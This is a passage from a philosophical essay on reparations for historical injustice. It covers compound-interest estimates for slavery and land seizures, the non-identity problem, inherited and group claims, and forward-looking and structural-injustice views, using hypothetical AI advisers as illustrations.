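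Sanderson replies to Waldron that the uncertainty is smaller for peoples than for individuals. A person might sell a field for many reasons, but many Indigenous peoples have found the idea of selling their land inconceivable, so it is fairly safe to suppose that they would have kept it. It is harder to say what they would have earned from it.

### A dollar after 160 years

Even a well-documented loss can lead to very different sums depending on the interest applied. With compound interest, each year's interest earns interest in later years, so a loss of *L* grows to *L*(1 + *r*)^*t* after *t* years at a yearly rate *r*.

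| Yearly rate | $1 after 50 years | After 100 years | After 160 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $4.38 | $19 | $113 |
| 6% | $18.42 | $339 | about $11,200 |

Doubling the rate makes the sum about four times as large after 50 years and about a hundred times as large after 160. In a similar example from Cowen, a $1 billion loss grows over 200 years to $369.4 billion at 3% and $17.3 trillion at 5%.

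The choice of interest rate depends partly on what the victims would have done with the money. Suppose a family could have earned 6% a year on its savings. If it had reinvested everything, each dollar would have become about $11,200. If it had spent half of each year's return, its savings would have grown at 3%, and each dollar would have become $113. The family also lost the enjoyment of what it would have spent, but that loss fell mostly on people who are now dead.

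### Two estimates for slavery

Craemer (2021), in *The Wealth Gap and Lost Wages due to Slavery*, estimated enslaved people's unpaid wages in the United States from 1776 to 1860 for California's reparations task force. He took the enslaved population from censuses, filled in the years between them, and multiplied each year's population by the hourly wage of an unskilled free worker. He counted all 24 hours of every day, because enslaved people had no control over any of them, and deducted nothing for food or shelter. In 1790, for example, the unpaid wages of 697,681 enslaved people at 2 cents an hour came to about $122 million.

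At 3% interest, Craemer's estimate is $19.14 trillion in 2019 dollars. At 6%, it is $6.6 quadrillion, about 345 times as much. Counting 12 hours a day instead of 24 would only halve the total. Craemer chose 3% as a cautious figure, but notes that Georgetown University's 1838 contract to sell 272 enslaved people specified 6%. He calls the interest rate the most important figure to negotiate. His estimate leaves out colonial slavery, later discrimination, and pain and suffering.

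In *Quantification of Reparations for Transatlantic Chattel Slavery*, Bazelon, Vargas and colleagues (2023) estimate that slavery harmed 19 million people in the Americas and the Caribbean over four centuries. They add up separate amounts for lost earnings, loss of liberty, personal injury, mental anguish and gender-based violence, for a total of $77 trillion to $108 trillion for the period of slavery. The lower figure uses an interest rate of 2.3%, based on how the value of labour has risen, and the higher one uses 2.5%.

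Bazelon and colleagues add $22.9 trillion for the period since abolition, based on the present wealth gap between Black people in the region and their former colonisers. This brings the total to between $100 trillion and $131 trillion. They consider this an underestimate because they could not put a price on harms such as the loss of family and identity. By using the wealth gap, they avoid tracing each later injury, but they have to assume that there would be no gap without slavery and discrimination.

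Other methods give other figures for the United States. Craemer, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Wealth Implications of Slavery and Racial Discrimination for African American Descendants*, obtained about $12 trillion with a method based on land and about $13 trillion with one based on the prices of enslaved people. At the low end, Good Morning America reports $14 billion to $28 billion for 2018, using a method that the economists Ransom and Sutch applied to slaveholders' profits between 1806 and 1860. That method deducts the cost of enslaved people's upkeep. The estimates differ mainly because they count different losses and adjust them to the present in different ways.

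### How far back to go

Compounding also makes it important to decide how far back to look. Cowen asks whether the Mongol sack of Baghdad in 1258 should still matter, and whether a government that returns land to the Navajo should also return some Navajo land to the Hopi, who say the Navajo took it from them. Most people have some ancestors who were robbed or oppressed. The claims can also exceed the wealth available to meet them. By some estimates, the property confiscated from Hungarian Jews during the Second World War was worth as much as Hungary's entire national wealth.

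Cowen argues that a strict right to restitution usually ends with the generation that suffered the wrong. If a thief robs a woman, he violates her rights. Her children may lose an inheritance, but she could have spent the money, so they had no right to it. Cowen compares them to a man who misses a profitable diamond sale because a fascist government has imprisoned his rich customer. The customer should get his money back, but few people would think the seller is entitled to the profit he would have made.

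He allows exceptions where an old theft still leaves people without basic necessities, where the dead had wishes that deserve respect, and where the victim was a tribe that still exists. Even then he favours small, partly symbolic awards, because tribes change and the size of the loss becomes less certain.

The diamond seller is a poor comparison for the land case. He was a stranger hoping for a sale, whereas the people's present members belong to the community that owned the land. Cowen concedes much of this by making an exception for tribes. He also notes that if claims died with the tribe, aggressors would have a reason to destroy all trace of it. His case for small awards is stronger where individuals owned the property and their heirs are now comfortable.

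### Could a far more capable AI work it out?

Some of the uncertainty comes from missing evidence. The families owned a definite number of cattle in 1850, even if every ledger has burned. A far more capable AI might work out that number from tax rolls, letters and the size of old enclosures. It could also study similar peoples who kept their land and estimate what they earned from it. This might narrow the range of plausible losses a great deal.

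There may be no fact about whether the people would have sold the land to a railway company in 1890. Nobody made them an offer, so they never decided. On the philosopher David Lewis's account, a claim about what would have happened is true if it holds in all the possible histories most like the real one. If the people sell in some of those histories and refuse in others, it is not true that they would have sold or that they would have kept the land, and more evidence would not settle the question.

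An AI could still offer probabilities. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that the people would have kept the land and would now be $80 million richer, and a 30% chance that they would have sold it and would be only $10 million richer. The average is $59 million. Goodin and Barry's treatment of the Harvard bribe, which multiplies the benefit by the chance that the bribe took place, suggests paying the average. Cowen's caution suggests paying less. The people could reply that the state's own wrong created the uncertainty, so the state should bear the risk and pay $80 million. The AI's forecast is the same in each case, and the disagreement is about who should bear the loss if the payment is too high or too low.

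Even a confident forecast could leave a moral question. Suppose the AI is almost certain that the people would have mortgaged the land and lost it when a bank failed in 1893. By the counterfactual measure, the seizure might not have harmed their descendants. But the state would then be excusing the seizure by citing a mistake that the people never had the chance to make.

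## Can people be owed repair for wrongs without which they would not exist?

An adviser who wants to work out how much the seizure of the land harmed the claimants has to compare their lives with the lives they would have had without it. This assumes that they would have been born anyway. If the state had left the land alone in 1850, the families there would have met other people, married at other times and had other children, so almost everyone who now asks for compensation would never have existed.

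Philosophers call this the non-identity problem: it is hard to explain how an act can harm people who would never have existed without it.

### The girl who could have waited

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child. Her advisers tell her that this will be worse for the child, because she would be a better mother in a few years. But if she waited, she would have a different child, from a different egg and sperm, and the son she actually has would never exist. His life is worth living. Parfit still thinks she should wait, but he denies that having the child now is worse for her son.

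Large policies raise the same problem. In another of Parfit's cases, a technician is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. The same people would have existed if he had checked it, so his laziness made them worse off. Suppose instead that a community chooses a risky energy policy, which raises its standard of living for two centuries and then causes a similar disaster. The policy affects whom people marry and when they have children. After 200 years, nobody alive would have existed under the safer policy, so the victims cannot complain that the safer policy would have been better for them.

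Parfit points out that even small events have such effects. During the British miners' strike of 1974, television went off the air an hour early, which changed the timing of thousands of conceptions.

Slavery and conquest disrupted people's lives enough to change when they conceived children. Suppose Mara, born in 1990, belongs to the people in the land case. If her ancestors had their children at about 28, she has 30 ancestors born after the seizure. If any one of them had been conceived at a different time, a different person would have been born in her place. Meyer notes in *Reparations and Symbolic Restitution* that the problem does not arise for surviving victims, who existed before the wrong and are plainly worse off for it.

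### The argument in six steps

*Reparations Reconstructed* draws the harsh conclusion that almost certainly nobody is entitled to reparations for events before their own conception. Lambrecht sets out the reasoning as a numbered argument. With one of its premises split in two, it runs:

1. A person has a claim to redress for a wrong only if that wrong harmed that person.
2. A wrong harms a person only if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.
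3. Without the historical injustice, the people now claiming redress for it would never have existed.
4. A person whose life is worth living is not worse off than if they had never existed.
5. So the historical injustice did not harm the people now claiming redress for it (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So they have no claim to redress for it (from 1 and 5).

The argument is consistent with slavery and conquest having been wrong, and with the people who lived through them having had a claim. Premise 4 requires only that never existing would not have been better, so accepting it does not require calling existence a benefit. Few descendants would want to deny premise 4 about their own lives, so most replies attack one of the first three premises.

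### A fresh wrong to each generation

Like Butt, the philosopher George Sher treats a failure to pay compensation as a second wrong, and he bases the descendants' claim on it. If the failure continues after the victim has conceived a child, it can harm the child too. Cohen (2009), in *Compensation for Historic Injustices*, attributes the same argument to another philosopher, Bernard Boxill.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Black Reparations* entry illustrates it with two freed slaves, Tom and Beulah. The government releases them without compensation and denies them the rights of citizens. It continues to withhold both after Beulah conceives a daughter, Eulah. Nothing the government does after the conception can be a condition of Eulah's existence, but it keeps her parents, and therefore her, in poverty and ignorance. If the government had paid her parents when Eulah was a baby,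 the same girl would have had a better life. Premise 3 is therefore true of slavery but false of the continuing refusal to pay.

Eulah's claim is for her own losses, which may be larger or smaller than what the government owed her parents. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man who owes $100 for breaking someone's arm. If he refuses to pay and the victim spends a month in pain with the arm untreated, he might owe another $1,000.

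The same argument applies to Eulah's children and to each later generation, down to someone like Mara. How much of the loss reaches her depends on how much each generation passes on. If every child bears half of a parent's uncompensated loss, the fifth generation bears about 3% of the original. If the loss instead grows by a fifth with each generation, because poor parents cannot pay for school, the fifth generation's loss is about two and a half times the original.

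Meyer expects such claims to weaken over time, because descendants' circumstances increasingly result from their own choices and those of the generations in between. In 2006, he applied this to the descendants of Palestinian refugees. Most were children or grandchildren of people Israeli forces had expelled, so he judged their claim to compensation still strong.

Blaming later governments does not always avoid the problem. Fullinwider argues that if the United States had vigorously protected Black Americans' civil and voting rights after 1865, the legacy of slavery would have largely faded. The encyclopedia's entry casts doubt on this because he relies on the success of European immigrants, who had not been through slavery and whom prosperous white Americans were more willing to befriend and marry. Even if Fullinwider is right, a law passed in 1890 helped determine who was born in 1990, just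 as slavery did, so only wrongs committed since the claimant's own conception count for Sher's purposes.

Lambrecht (2024), in *On the necessity of a pluralist theory of reparations for historical injustice*, objects that redress for a later wrong is not redress for the original one. Suppose you live in Freedonia because your ancestors were indentured servants there, and somebody steals your bicycle. Your ancestors' servitude is part of why you were there to be robbed, but getting the bicycle back does nothing to redress that servitude.

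The bicycle example doesn't seem to settle the matter, because the theft is too loosely connected to the servitude. The thief could have robbed you in the same way if your family had moved to Freedonia for the weather. But a government can fail to compensate people for slavery only if somebody enslaved them, so the earlier wrong is part of what makes the later one wrong. Still, Lambrecht is right that the claim has changed. Mara would receive compensation for what the state has withheld since about 1990, and only if her parents had a valid claim then.

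### An inherited debt

Boxill also defends a simpler reply. The people whom slaveholders and governments wronged had a right to reparations, but nobody paid them, so the right passed to their heirs. This reply denies premise 1, since the heirs claim redress for a harm done to someone else.

Heirs claiming a debt do not normally have to show that they would have existed without the events that created it. Suppose a careless driver injures a woman, who then marries the nurse she meets in hospital. The driver never pays the damages he owes her. Her grandson exists only because of the crash, but that is no reason to let the driver keep the money.

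Thompson (2009), in *Historical Responsibility and Liberal Society*, asks how anyone else can inherit an entitlement that enslaved people had because of harm done to them. If their descendants also suffer, she says, that gives rise to a different claim. The objection is stronger for some remedies than for others. An heir can collect an unpaid sum of money, but it is less clear that she can accept an apology for a beating she never received. Cowen's objection that the victims might have spent the money also applies, although Butt's example of the unpaid gambler suggests that a debtor cannot rely on it.

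A further worry is that the debtors are dead too. The encyclopedia's entry replies with an argument from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who held that the victor in a just war may claim damages from the estates of those who fought unjustly. Their children inherit less, but they are not being punished for their fathers' crimes, because that part of the estate was never rightfully theirs. Locke added that if there is too little for both, the children's subsistence comes before the victor's damages.

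The entry concedes that tracing slaveholders' estates to their present owners would be nearly hopeless, so it extends the debt to almost the whole white population of the time, arguing that people who did not openly dissent from slavery consented to it. This is less convincing, because abolitionists did dissent, and in the Deep South dissent could be risky. The land case does not need this argument, because the debtor is a state that still exists.

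How much people inherit has little to do with their present needs. Suppose the state owed two people $1 million each in 1850, and the debts earned no interest. If the first person and each descendant had three children, the fifth generation would have 243 heirs, who would get about $4,100 each. If the second person and each descendant had only one child, a single heir would get the whole million, even if she were already rich.

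### Claims that belong to a people

The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan, writing about colonialism, argues that the claimant can be a nation or people instead of an individual. A people that existed before the wrong may still exist, and its present members can claim on its behalf as trustees, even if nobody wronged them personally. In that case, premise 3 is false, because the people would have existed without the wrong.

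The reply fits the land case. Mara's people signed a treaty in 1842, eight years before the seizure, and they still exist as a group even though their members have changed. Their claim doesn't depend on whether Mara would have been born without the seizure, just as a company's claim doesn't depend on whether a particular shareholder would have been born.

Wenar answers that injustice also creates peoples. Separate kingdoms and tribes have often come to think of themselves as one nation only while resisting foreign rule, so the original conquest cannot have harmed that nation. Similarly, African Americans would not exist as a group without slavery. Wenar adds that a theory limited to peoples cannot help individual claimants such as the later descendants of Polish landowners. According to Truccone's *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, the philosopher David Heyd also denies that appealing to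 groups avoids the non-identity problem.

Wenar's answer still allows some group claims, because a state can wrong a people after oppression has created it. If African Americans were already a people by 1865, they can claim as a people for the legal segregation that followed, just as Eulah can claim for what happened after her conception. The enslavement that created the group would be harder to include. Leaving it out is a serious omission for a theory of reparations for slavery, though not for a theory of treaty claims.

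### Harm as falling below a minimum

Meyer rejects premise 2, that an act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. He thinks an act can also harm a person by causing their life to fall below a minimum standard, even if they would not have existed without it. His example is Robert, a descendant of enslaved people. If Robert's life is below the standard because of what slaveholders did to his ancestors, slavery has harmed him, and full compensation would bring him up to the standard. If the standard were 60 on a well-being scale and Robert were at 45, full compensation would raise him by 15 points. A cousin at 70 would have no such claim.

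Meyer counts an act as harmful if it pushes someone below a decent minimum or leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Lambrecht objects that stealing a bicycle seldom pushes anyone below such a minimum, yet the thief obviously owes the owner something. This objection would be decisive if the minimum were Meyer's only test, but the theft counts as harm under the second test because it leaves the owner worse off.

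Lambrecht's other example is harder for Meyer. Many descendants of Jews who fled pogroms for North America now live well above any plausible minimum, so on Meyer's view the pogroms did not harm them. Meyer could accept this, since he holds that people are not entitled to compensation merely because their ancestors were wronged. He also thinks the living have duties to dead victims, including a duty to give them the reputation they deserve. The descendants could therefore ask for a memorial, but not for money.

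The minimum also makes history less important than many claimants would like. Suppose a flood has left Robert's neighbour at 45 too. Distributive justice would presumably require helping both. Slavery would then explain why a particular state or company should pay for Robert, but it might not entitle him to more than his neighbour.

One could define harm differently. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman holds that an act harms people if it puts them in a bad state, such as pain, deformity or early death, even when it benefits them overall. Lambrecht replies that a short list of bad states leaves out theft, while a longer one includes too many. For example, if a passer-by tramples your prizewinning lawn to save you from drowning in your pond, he has damaged something you care about, but he does not seem to owe you for it.

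### Wronged without being worse off

A person can wrong someone without making anyone worse off. In an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein, a man sneaks into a stranger's house and sleeps in the bed while the owner is away. The owner loses nothing and never finds out, but the man has still wronged the owner.

This casts doubt on premise 1 and separates two kinds of claim. A harm-based claim arises because a wrong left the claimant worse off, while a wrong-based claim arises because the claimant was wronged, with or without a loss. Descendants who make a wrong-based claim don't have to show that they would have been better off without slavery or conquest, but they do have to show that the injustice wronged them as well as their ancestors, which is strange if it ended a century before they were born.

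Rahul Kumar argues that some acts wrong a whole type of person. American slavery treated Black people as having an inferior status in public life, which insulted every Black person, including those not yet born. Thompson argues that slavery also wronged family lines, by keeping families in perpetual bondage and preventing parents from caring for their children. On colonial wrongs, Sanderson argues that Canada subordinated Indigenous governments to its own and still does, so it continues to violate Indigenous people's right to develop their own political institutions.

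In his 2024 article, Lambrecht points out that the first two accounts cover only part of the wrong of slavery. Nobody has held today's Black Americans in bondage, so they are not victims of the bondage itself and cannot claim redress for it as victims. Kumar and Thompson both accept this limitation. Lambrecht concludes that a good theory of reparations needs more than one source of claims.

Wrong-based claims also face a difficulty once the insult is over. If Black Americans still have a lower status, justice requires changing that, whatever caused it. Lambrecht, discussing a related theory by Motchoulski, explains that raising people's status counts as reparation only if the inequality is suitably connected to the past injustice, for instance because the injustice produced or maintained it. But then somebody has to prove that slavery helped cause today's inequality, and wrong-based claims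 were supposed to make such proof unnecessary.

Another objection is that the descendants would have waived their rights. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would clearly have agreed. Mara would not exist without the seizure, so perhaps she would have agreed to it too, in which case it did not wrong her.

Lambrecht first replies that a right leaves the decision to its holder, and nobody may waive it for her just because she has good reason to. The surgeon's case may make this reply inconclusive. The second, better reply is that Mara would be agreeing to soldiers driving her ancestors from their homes, which she has strong moral reasons not to do, even if her existence depends on it.

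### Lambrecht's case against harm-based claims

Lambrecht's October 2025 article, *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, uses the difference between harm and wrong to answer Waldron's supersession thesis, which holds that changed circumstances can end a duty to undo an injustice. Lambrecht accepts, for the sake of argument, both the thesis and Harrison's reply that it may rule out restitution without ruling out other forms of repair. But Harrison bases the claim to those other forms on a loss, which exposes the claim to two further problems.

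The first is non-identity. If a claim requires a loss, descendants have to show that the original wrong left them worse off, but they would not have existed without it. Mara cannot be compared with her own earlier condition, since she had none before the wrong. Asking how well off she ought to have been does not help either, if this means how she would have fared had the state acted rightly. Lambrecht argues that definitions without a comparison, such as Meyer's and Harman's, fail for the reasons given above.

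The second problem is causal. Suppose a Black American alive today is worse off than he should be. Slavery made the difference only if he would not have been in this position without it. But so much has happened since that other policies might have left him just as badly off. This doubt would remain even if his existence did not depend on slavery.

A looser definition of cause gives too many people a claim. The legal scholar Richard Wright defines a cause as a necessary part of some set of events that together are enough to produce the result. Suppose a thief takes a woman's bicycle, so she rides the bus, catches a cold there and gives it to a colleague, who cancels a holiday in the Bahamas. The resort's owner loses money. Under Wright's definition, the theft is one of the causes of that loss, but the thief owes the owner nothing.

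One might limit redress to people whom the wrongdoer actually wronged. Lambrecht responds with the case of a driver who blocks a man's driveway. The man takes a bus instead, and terrorists attack it. The driver wronged him but does not owe him compensation for his injuries.

These examples show that wrongfully causing a loss is not enough to create a debt for it. But they don't rule out harm-based claims, because courts routinely handle such cases by excluding losses that are too remote or unforeseeable. The driver could not have foreseen a terrorist attack, whereas a government that leaves freed people without land, wages or schools can easily foresee that their children will be poor. This gives Sher a possible answer to the causal problem, and Lambrecht grants that later wrongs in a chain may harm people alive today.

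Others avoid tracing individual losses by arguing that many injustices together produced an unfair social structure, which a society should repair. Lambrecht supports such repair but counts it as forward-looking, because the reason for it is that the structure is unjust now, and that reason would hold whatever the structure's origin. Such repair also may not include the things that victims often want most, such as an admission of what the wrongdoer did.

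Wrong-based claims avoid both problems. If the injustice wronged Mara, her claim does not depend on what her life would have been like without it, or on which event caused her present difficulties. She can then also use Harrison's distinction between restitution and other repair. If supersession rules out returning the land, the state may still owe her an apology, compensation, or support for the political institutions it destroyed.

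Much depends on whether past acts can wrong people living now. Lambrecht describes Kumar's and Sanderson's accounts of how they can, but endorses neither. Someone who rejects every such account will not think that Mara has a claim based on a wrong. The article also leaves aside claims by groups and does not settle who must pay.

Above all, it leaves open how much anyone is owed. Lambrecht treats this as a separate question and mentions several possible answers: compensation might restore whatever the wrongdoer interfered with, cover losses that prolong the original wrong, or depend on a moral argument about the kind of injury involved.

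The non-identity problem may return here. Lambrecht says that compensation should help to bring about "the situation that ought to have occurred". That situation is easy to imagine for a stolen bicycle. But if the state had kept its treaty, Mara would not have existed, so there is no income she would have had. A wrong-based theorist can ask what it would take to give her equal standing today, or to let her people govern themselves. Either might be expensive, but nobody could calculate the cost by compounding the value of the land since 1850.

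### Three applicants

Suppose the government decides to pay and asks an AI to draw up the rules on who qualifies. Mara applies. She is poor partly because of the seizure. Owen, a wealthy surgeon, descends from the same families, but his grandparents left the community and he has never been a member. Ines has no ancestors among those families, but she married into the people, which accepts her as a full member. She earns a comfortable salary.

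| Basis of the claim | Mara | Owen | Ines | What determines the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to compensate parents | Yes | Only if it has left him worse off | Probably not | The applicant's own loss since conception |
| Inherited debt | Yes | Yes | No | The original debt and the number of heirs |
| A people that persists | As a member | No | As a member | The people's loss |
| A minimum standard of life | Yes | No | No | The distance to the minimum |
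| A wrong without a loss | Yes | Depends on the wrong | Depends on the wrong | Unsettled |

Mara qualifies in every row, but for different amounts, and as a member of the people she might receive a share of a common fund instead of a cheque. Whether Owen and Ines qualify depends on the theory. If the AI's application form requires a family tree, it favours Owen, and if it requires proof of membership, it favours Ines. A form based only on income would exclude them both. Each form implies an answer to why the state owes anything, though an official might take these requirements for administrative details.

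The AI could combine several theories. Eulah, for example, could claim for her own losses and also inherit her parents' claim. The AI would then have to avoid paying twice for the same loss, and to decide what to do about Owen if there wasn't enough money.

### Comparing outcomes instead of people

Parfit responds to the energy policy case by denying that an effect must be worse for somebody to be bad. He imagines two medical programmes, only one of which a government can afford. The first would treat women during pregnancy, preventing a disability in 1,000 children a year. The second would advise women to delay conception, so that 1,000 children are born without the disability instead of 1,000 different children with it. If the government cancels the first programme, the disabled children would otherwise have been healthy, whereas if it cancels the second, they would otherwise not have existed.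 Parfit thinks the two programmes are equally worthwhile.

He suggests that when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome with better lives is better, even if different people live them. Ranking outcomes by total or average happiness gives the same result. Such views can explain what is wrong with the risky energy policy without identifying anyone it makes worse off, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* entry warns that some theories of this kind have very unwelcome implications when the number of people varies.

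The future-only adviser counts only welfare from now on, so it has no non-identity problem to solve. Its totals don't depend on whether Mara would have existed without the seizure, or on whether the payment will affect who is born in 2060. But for the same reason, Mara has no special claim. A gain to her counts as much as an equal gain to a stranger. If she is poor, money may do more good for her than for Owen, but this would be just as true if her family had lost its land in a flood.

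Parfit limited his conclusion to general duties to benefit people and not to harm them. He set aside obligations between particular parties, such as those from promises. Someone could therefore accept his whole argument about energy policy and still think the state owes Mara's people what it promised them in 1842.

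## Can concern for the future alone justify reparations?

A future-only adviser could recommend paying Mara's people because of the payment's effects, but not just because the state made them a promise in 1842. Repairing old wrongs might deter governments from committing new ones, win the trust of people who have good reason to withhold it, and end disadvantages that the wrongs left behind. Wenar thinks these are the only reasons for repairing historical injustice. If he is right, an adviser that gives the past no weight of its own misses no reason for reparations.

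### Restoring what people expected to have

Wenar starts with a limited principle of repair that both sides can accept. If someone unjustly harms a person or an organised group, the victim should be returned as close as possible to their earlier position, to the extent that the harm upset their reasonable expectations about what they would have. Much of the law on injury and property damage works this way. The principle also explains why survivors of the Holocaust and the families of Argentina's disappeared have secure claims.

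On Wenar's account, a claim to reparations depends on what the victims actually expected, not what they were entitled to expect. A farmer whose land the state seizes has a claim because she expected to go on farming it. Her grandson, born after the seizure, has none because he never expected to have the farm. People born into slavery have no claim to reparations either. Wenar explains that repair means returning something to an earlier condition, and "one cannot repair what was never whole". People born into such conditions may still have a claim to income support, job training or a one-off payment, but he regards this as a matter of distributive justice.

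This is hard to accept when applied to people who were themselves born into slavery. If such a woman gains her freedom at 30, the limited principle implies that her former owner owes her no reparation for those thirty years, because she had never known anything else. Most people would think he owes her a great deal, even if the state now gives her a fair share of everything.

Two forward-looking arguments support the limited principle. Aggressors who expect to have to restore what they take have less reason to take it, and a victim whose plans a theft has disrupted usually gains more from getting the thing back than the thief loses. Both arguments can weaken. Wenar doubts that the threat of future reparations does much to deter colonialism, and once an occupier has become attached to a field, as Waldron describes, removing the occupier may do more harm than good. He finds this acceptable,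 since the law also sets time limits on claims and sometimes lets long occupation turn into ownership.

### Would anyone insist on reparations between equals?

Most claims by descendants go beyond the limited principle, and Wenar suspects that they appeal to people because the claimants are disadvantaged today. He quotes the writer Robert Penn Warren, who asked whether the descendants of a Massachusetts mill girl who died of "lint-lungs" in 1845 would have a claim on Washington in 1965. Wenar thinks the question sounds odd partly because nobody feels that those descendants are worse off than they should be. Similarly, Germans do not demand reparations for the bombing of Dresden, nor Americans for Pearl Harbor or the British burning of the White House in 1814, though many consider these events unjust.

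Wenar then proposes a test. Suppose Black and white Americans were now perfectly equal in wealth, power and prospects. Would you still insist on reparations for slavery if paying them would make the distribution less just? Or suppose that a society has made its worst-off group as well off as possible, and everyone in that group is white. Would you make them poorer to pay Black citizens who are better off? Wenar expects most theorists to say no, and concludes that these claims for reparations have no significant force apart from their overlap with distributive justice.

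The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a reason can be outweighed and still exist. For the weighing adviser, a claim outweighed by a large gain in welfare can still outweigh a small one. Butt makes a similar point about duties to repair the past in *What Structural Injustice Theory Leaves Out*. If more urgent duties always come first, he says, the others remain a source of moral regret, and people would have to act on them once they had met the urgent ones. The test may therefore show only that a fair distribution has priority.

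Blomfield (2021), in *Reparations and Egalitarianism*, objects that the test relies on too rigid a view of equality. Egalitarians do not usually think justice determines who should have each particular thing. Many distributions of land, artefacts and money could be equally fair, and history can be a reason to choose one over the others.

Imagine two equally prosperous peoples, one of which holds a valley that its grandparents took from the other. Exchanging the valley for land of the same value would make neither people richer. A forward-looking egalitarian might still support the exchange because the valley means more to the people who lost it. But if the present holders have come to love it just as much, concern for the future favors neither people, and anyone who still thinks the valley should be returned is counting the theft as a reason.

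Waligore goes further in *Redress for Colonial Injustice*. He imagines that Black South Africans no longer suffer any structural disadvantage, while white Afrikaners still hold a great deal of land that their ancestors stole. He thinks the holders could still have a duty to give up their unjust gains. He also accepts that reparations for slavery could leave Black Americans richer on average than white Americans, as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. Wenar's test, which he offers as something close to a proof, depends on a reaction that Waligore does not share.

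The test is also of little use for judging apologies, which need not make any distribution less equal. A people as rich and powerful as its neighbours could still want the state to admit that it hanged their leaders on false charges. Wenar could reply that the admission would improve relations between the living. Butt describes a case that helps show whether this is the only reason for it, because there is hardly any relationship to improve. A historian finds papers proving that a man the state executed for murder more than a century ago was framed. He had no children, and the descendants of his distant relatives are flourishing and have never heard of him, but his name has become a byword for a gruesome kind of killing.

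A forward-looking official could pardon him to show that the state corrects its mistakes. This is a real benefit, but it seems to leave out the man himself. Butt acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether anyone can owe duties to the dead. Someone who rejects such duties will have to explain the pardon by its effects on the living, or regard it as a kindness owed to no one.

### Trust as a precondition of fairness

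Wenar supports some repair beyond the limited principle, because he thinks a society may need it before distributive justice is possible. People cannot easily run fair institutions together if they do not respect or trust one another. In the worst cases, such as slavery, the dominant group did not recognise its victims as human. An apology or a payment can then be an official recognition of their equal status.

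On this account, the attitudes people inherit matter more than the assets. A young African American who has heard her family's stories may find it hard to trust the white Americans around her. Such distrust also damages public debate. Black Americans have reason to be suspicious when white people tell them that affirmative action is bad for minorities, and so do former colonies when former colonial powers recommend open markets, even if the arguments are sound. The other side can show that it has changed by apologising or by giving up something it values. For Wenar, whether a government should offer an apology, money or a museum in the capital depends on what would build trust.

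If the forecast for the payment to Mara's people had left out more than 20 units of such benefits, the future-only adviser would recommend the payment once the forecast was corrected.

However, these benefits depend on admitting fault, and a wrongdoer can pay money without doing so. In Waligore's example, Tom steals Jerry's bicycle and later gives him one for "humanitarian reasons", without admitting the theft. Jerry can cycle again, but little has changed between them. Japan's military forced Korean "comfort women" into sexual slavery, and the political theorist Catherine Lu criticises Japan on similar grounds for describing its funds for them as humanitarian.

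The same difficulty arises for Indigenous self-government. The philosopher Will Kymlicka once defended it by arguing that Indigenous peoples face greater disadvantages than other citizens. According to Waligore, the Indigenous scholar Dale Turner replied that this argument treats self-government as something Canada grants to its needier citizens, when the real question is whether Canada recognises Indigenous sovereignty. A government could therefore offer the right powers and still cause offence by the reason it gives for them.

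A forward-looking thinker can answer that officials should sincerely admit the wrong because sincerity builds trust. That seems right as practical advice, but an official who follows it will be apologising because of what the state did. To mean the apology, she would have to stop thinking about its benefits while she makes it.

### Reparations as building a just world

Táíwò's project in *Reconsidering Reparations* includes more than restoring trust. He argues that reparations for trans-Atlantic slavery and colonialism should consist in building a just social order worldwide. Beginning in the fifteenth century, European conquest and the slave trade created the first global political and economic system, which he calls "global racial empire". Most formal colonies are gone, but he thinks the system still distributes wealth and risk in much the same pattern.

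Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, as quoted in Blomfield's review of his book *Reconsidering Reparations*, compares this system to a network of water channels that carries advantages to some places and disadvantages to others. To extend the comparison, a single cash payment would be like delivering a tank of water to a dry district while leaving the channels as they are. Táíwò supports cash transfers, apologies and memorials, but worries that governments can easily reverse one-off measures, so he wants to combine them with lasting changes to prisons, housing, and food, water and energy systems. He links reparations to climate policy for the same reason, since climate change will do the most damage where people are already disadvantaged and could undo any gains.

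In the just world he describes, everyone would have what they need to survive, have some economic power, and take part in politics as an equal. Blomfield points out that this would be a good aim whatever had happened in the past. The world before the slave trade was also unjust, so it is not obvious why repairing the damage should require a just world now, or what the word "reparations" adds.

Táíwò's goal is forward-looking, but he uses history to decide who should pay for the change. He thinks the costs should fall more heavily on those who have inherited moral liabilities from slavery and colonialism, such as rich countries in the Global North and institutions that hold plunder.

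Dividing responsibility for reparations would be difficult. Blomfield lists Singapore, Ireland, Qatar, Bermuda, Finland and South Korea, all fairly rich, and asks how much of their wealth comes from global racial empire and how much they gained in spite of it. She suggests it may be more practical to treat a former coloniser as owing a debt to its former colonies. This would also be closer to the demands of the Caribbean Community's reparations commission, which addresses its claims to particular European governments and lists an apology first.

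### Injustice built into institutions

Táíwò's view resembles theories of structural injustice. Structural injustice arises when institutions, norms and material conditions put some people at an unfair disadvantage, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, bank employees who are only doing their jobs by following the company's lending policy may together leave Black borrowers without credit.

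The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that blame was the wrong response to such cases. Stark explains in *A path to repair of the past* that Young distinguished liability, which applies to those who directly cause a harm, from a responsibility shared by everyone who takes part in an unjust process. People who share this responsibility should organise to change the process, but they do not owe damages. Young held that it is too late to repair slavery or the killing and removal of Indigenous peoples, but she thought that a present injustice deserves more urgent attention if it continues an old one.

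Lu, who applies Young's ideas to colonialism, does not give old injustices that priority. She holds that, with few exceptions, a colonial wrong justifies special reparative measures only while it still contributes to oppression, exclusion or unjustified privilege. But she is less forgiving than Young of people who fail to reform an unjust structure. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that tribal governments had no inherent power to try non-Indians for crimes on reservations. Waligore reports that such crimes went largely unpunished as a result, and that Native American women suffer sexual violence at 2.5 times the rate of other American women. On Lu's reasoning, a state that leaves people exposed to such violence may owe compensation to the victims or their families, even though it did not commit the attacks.

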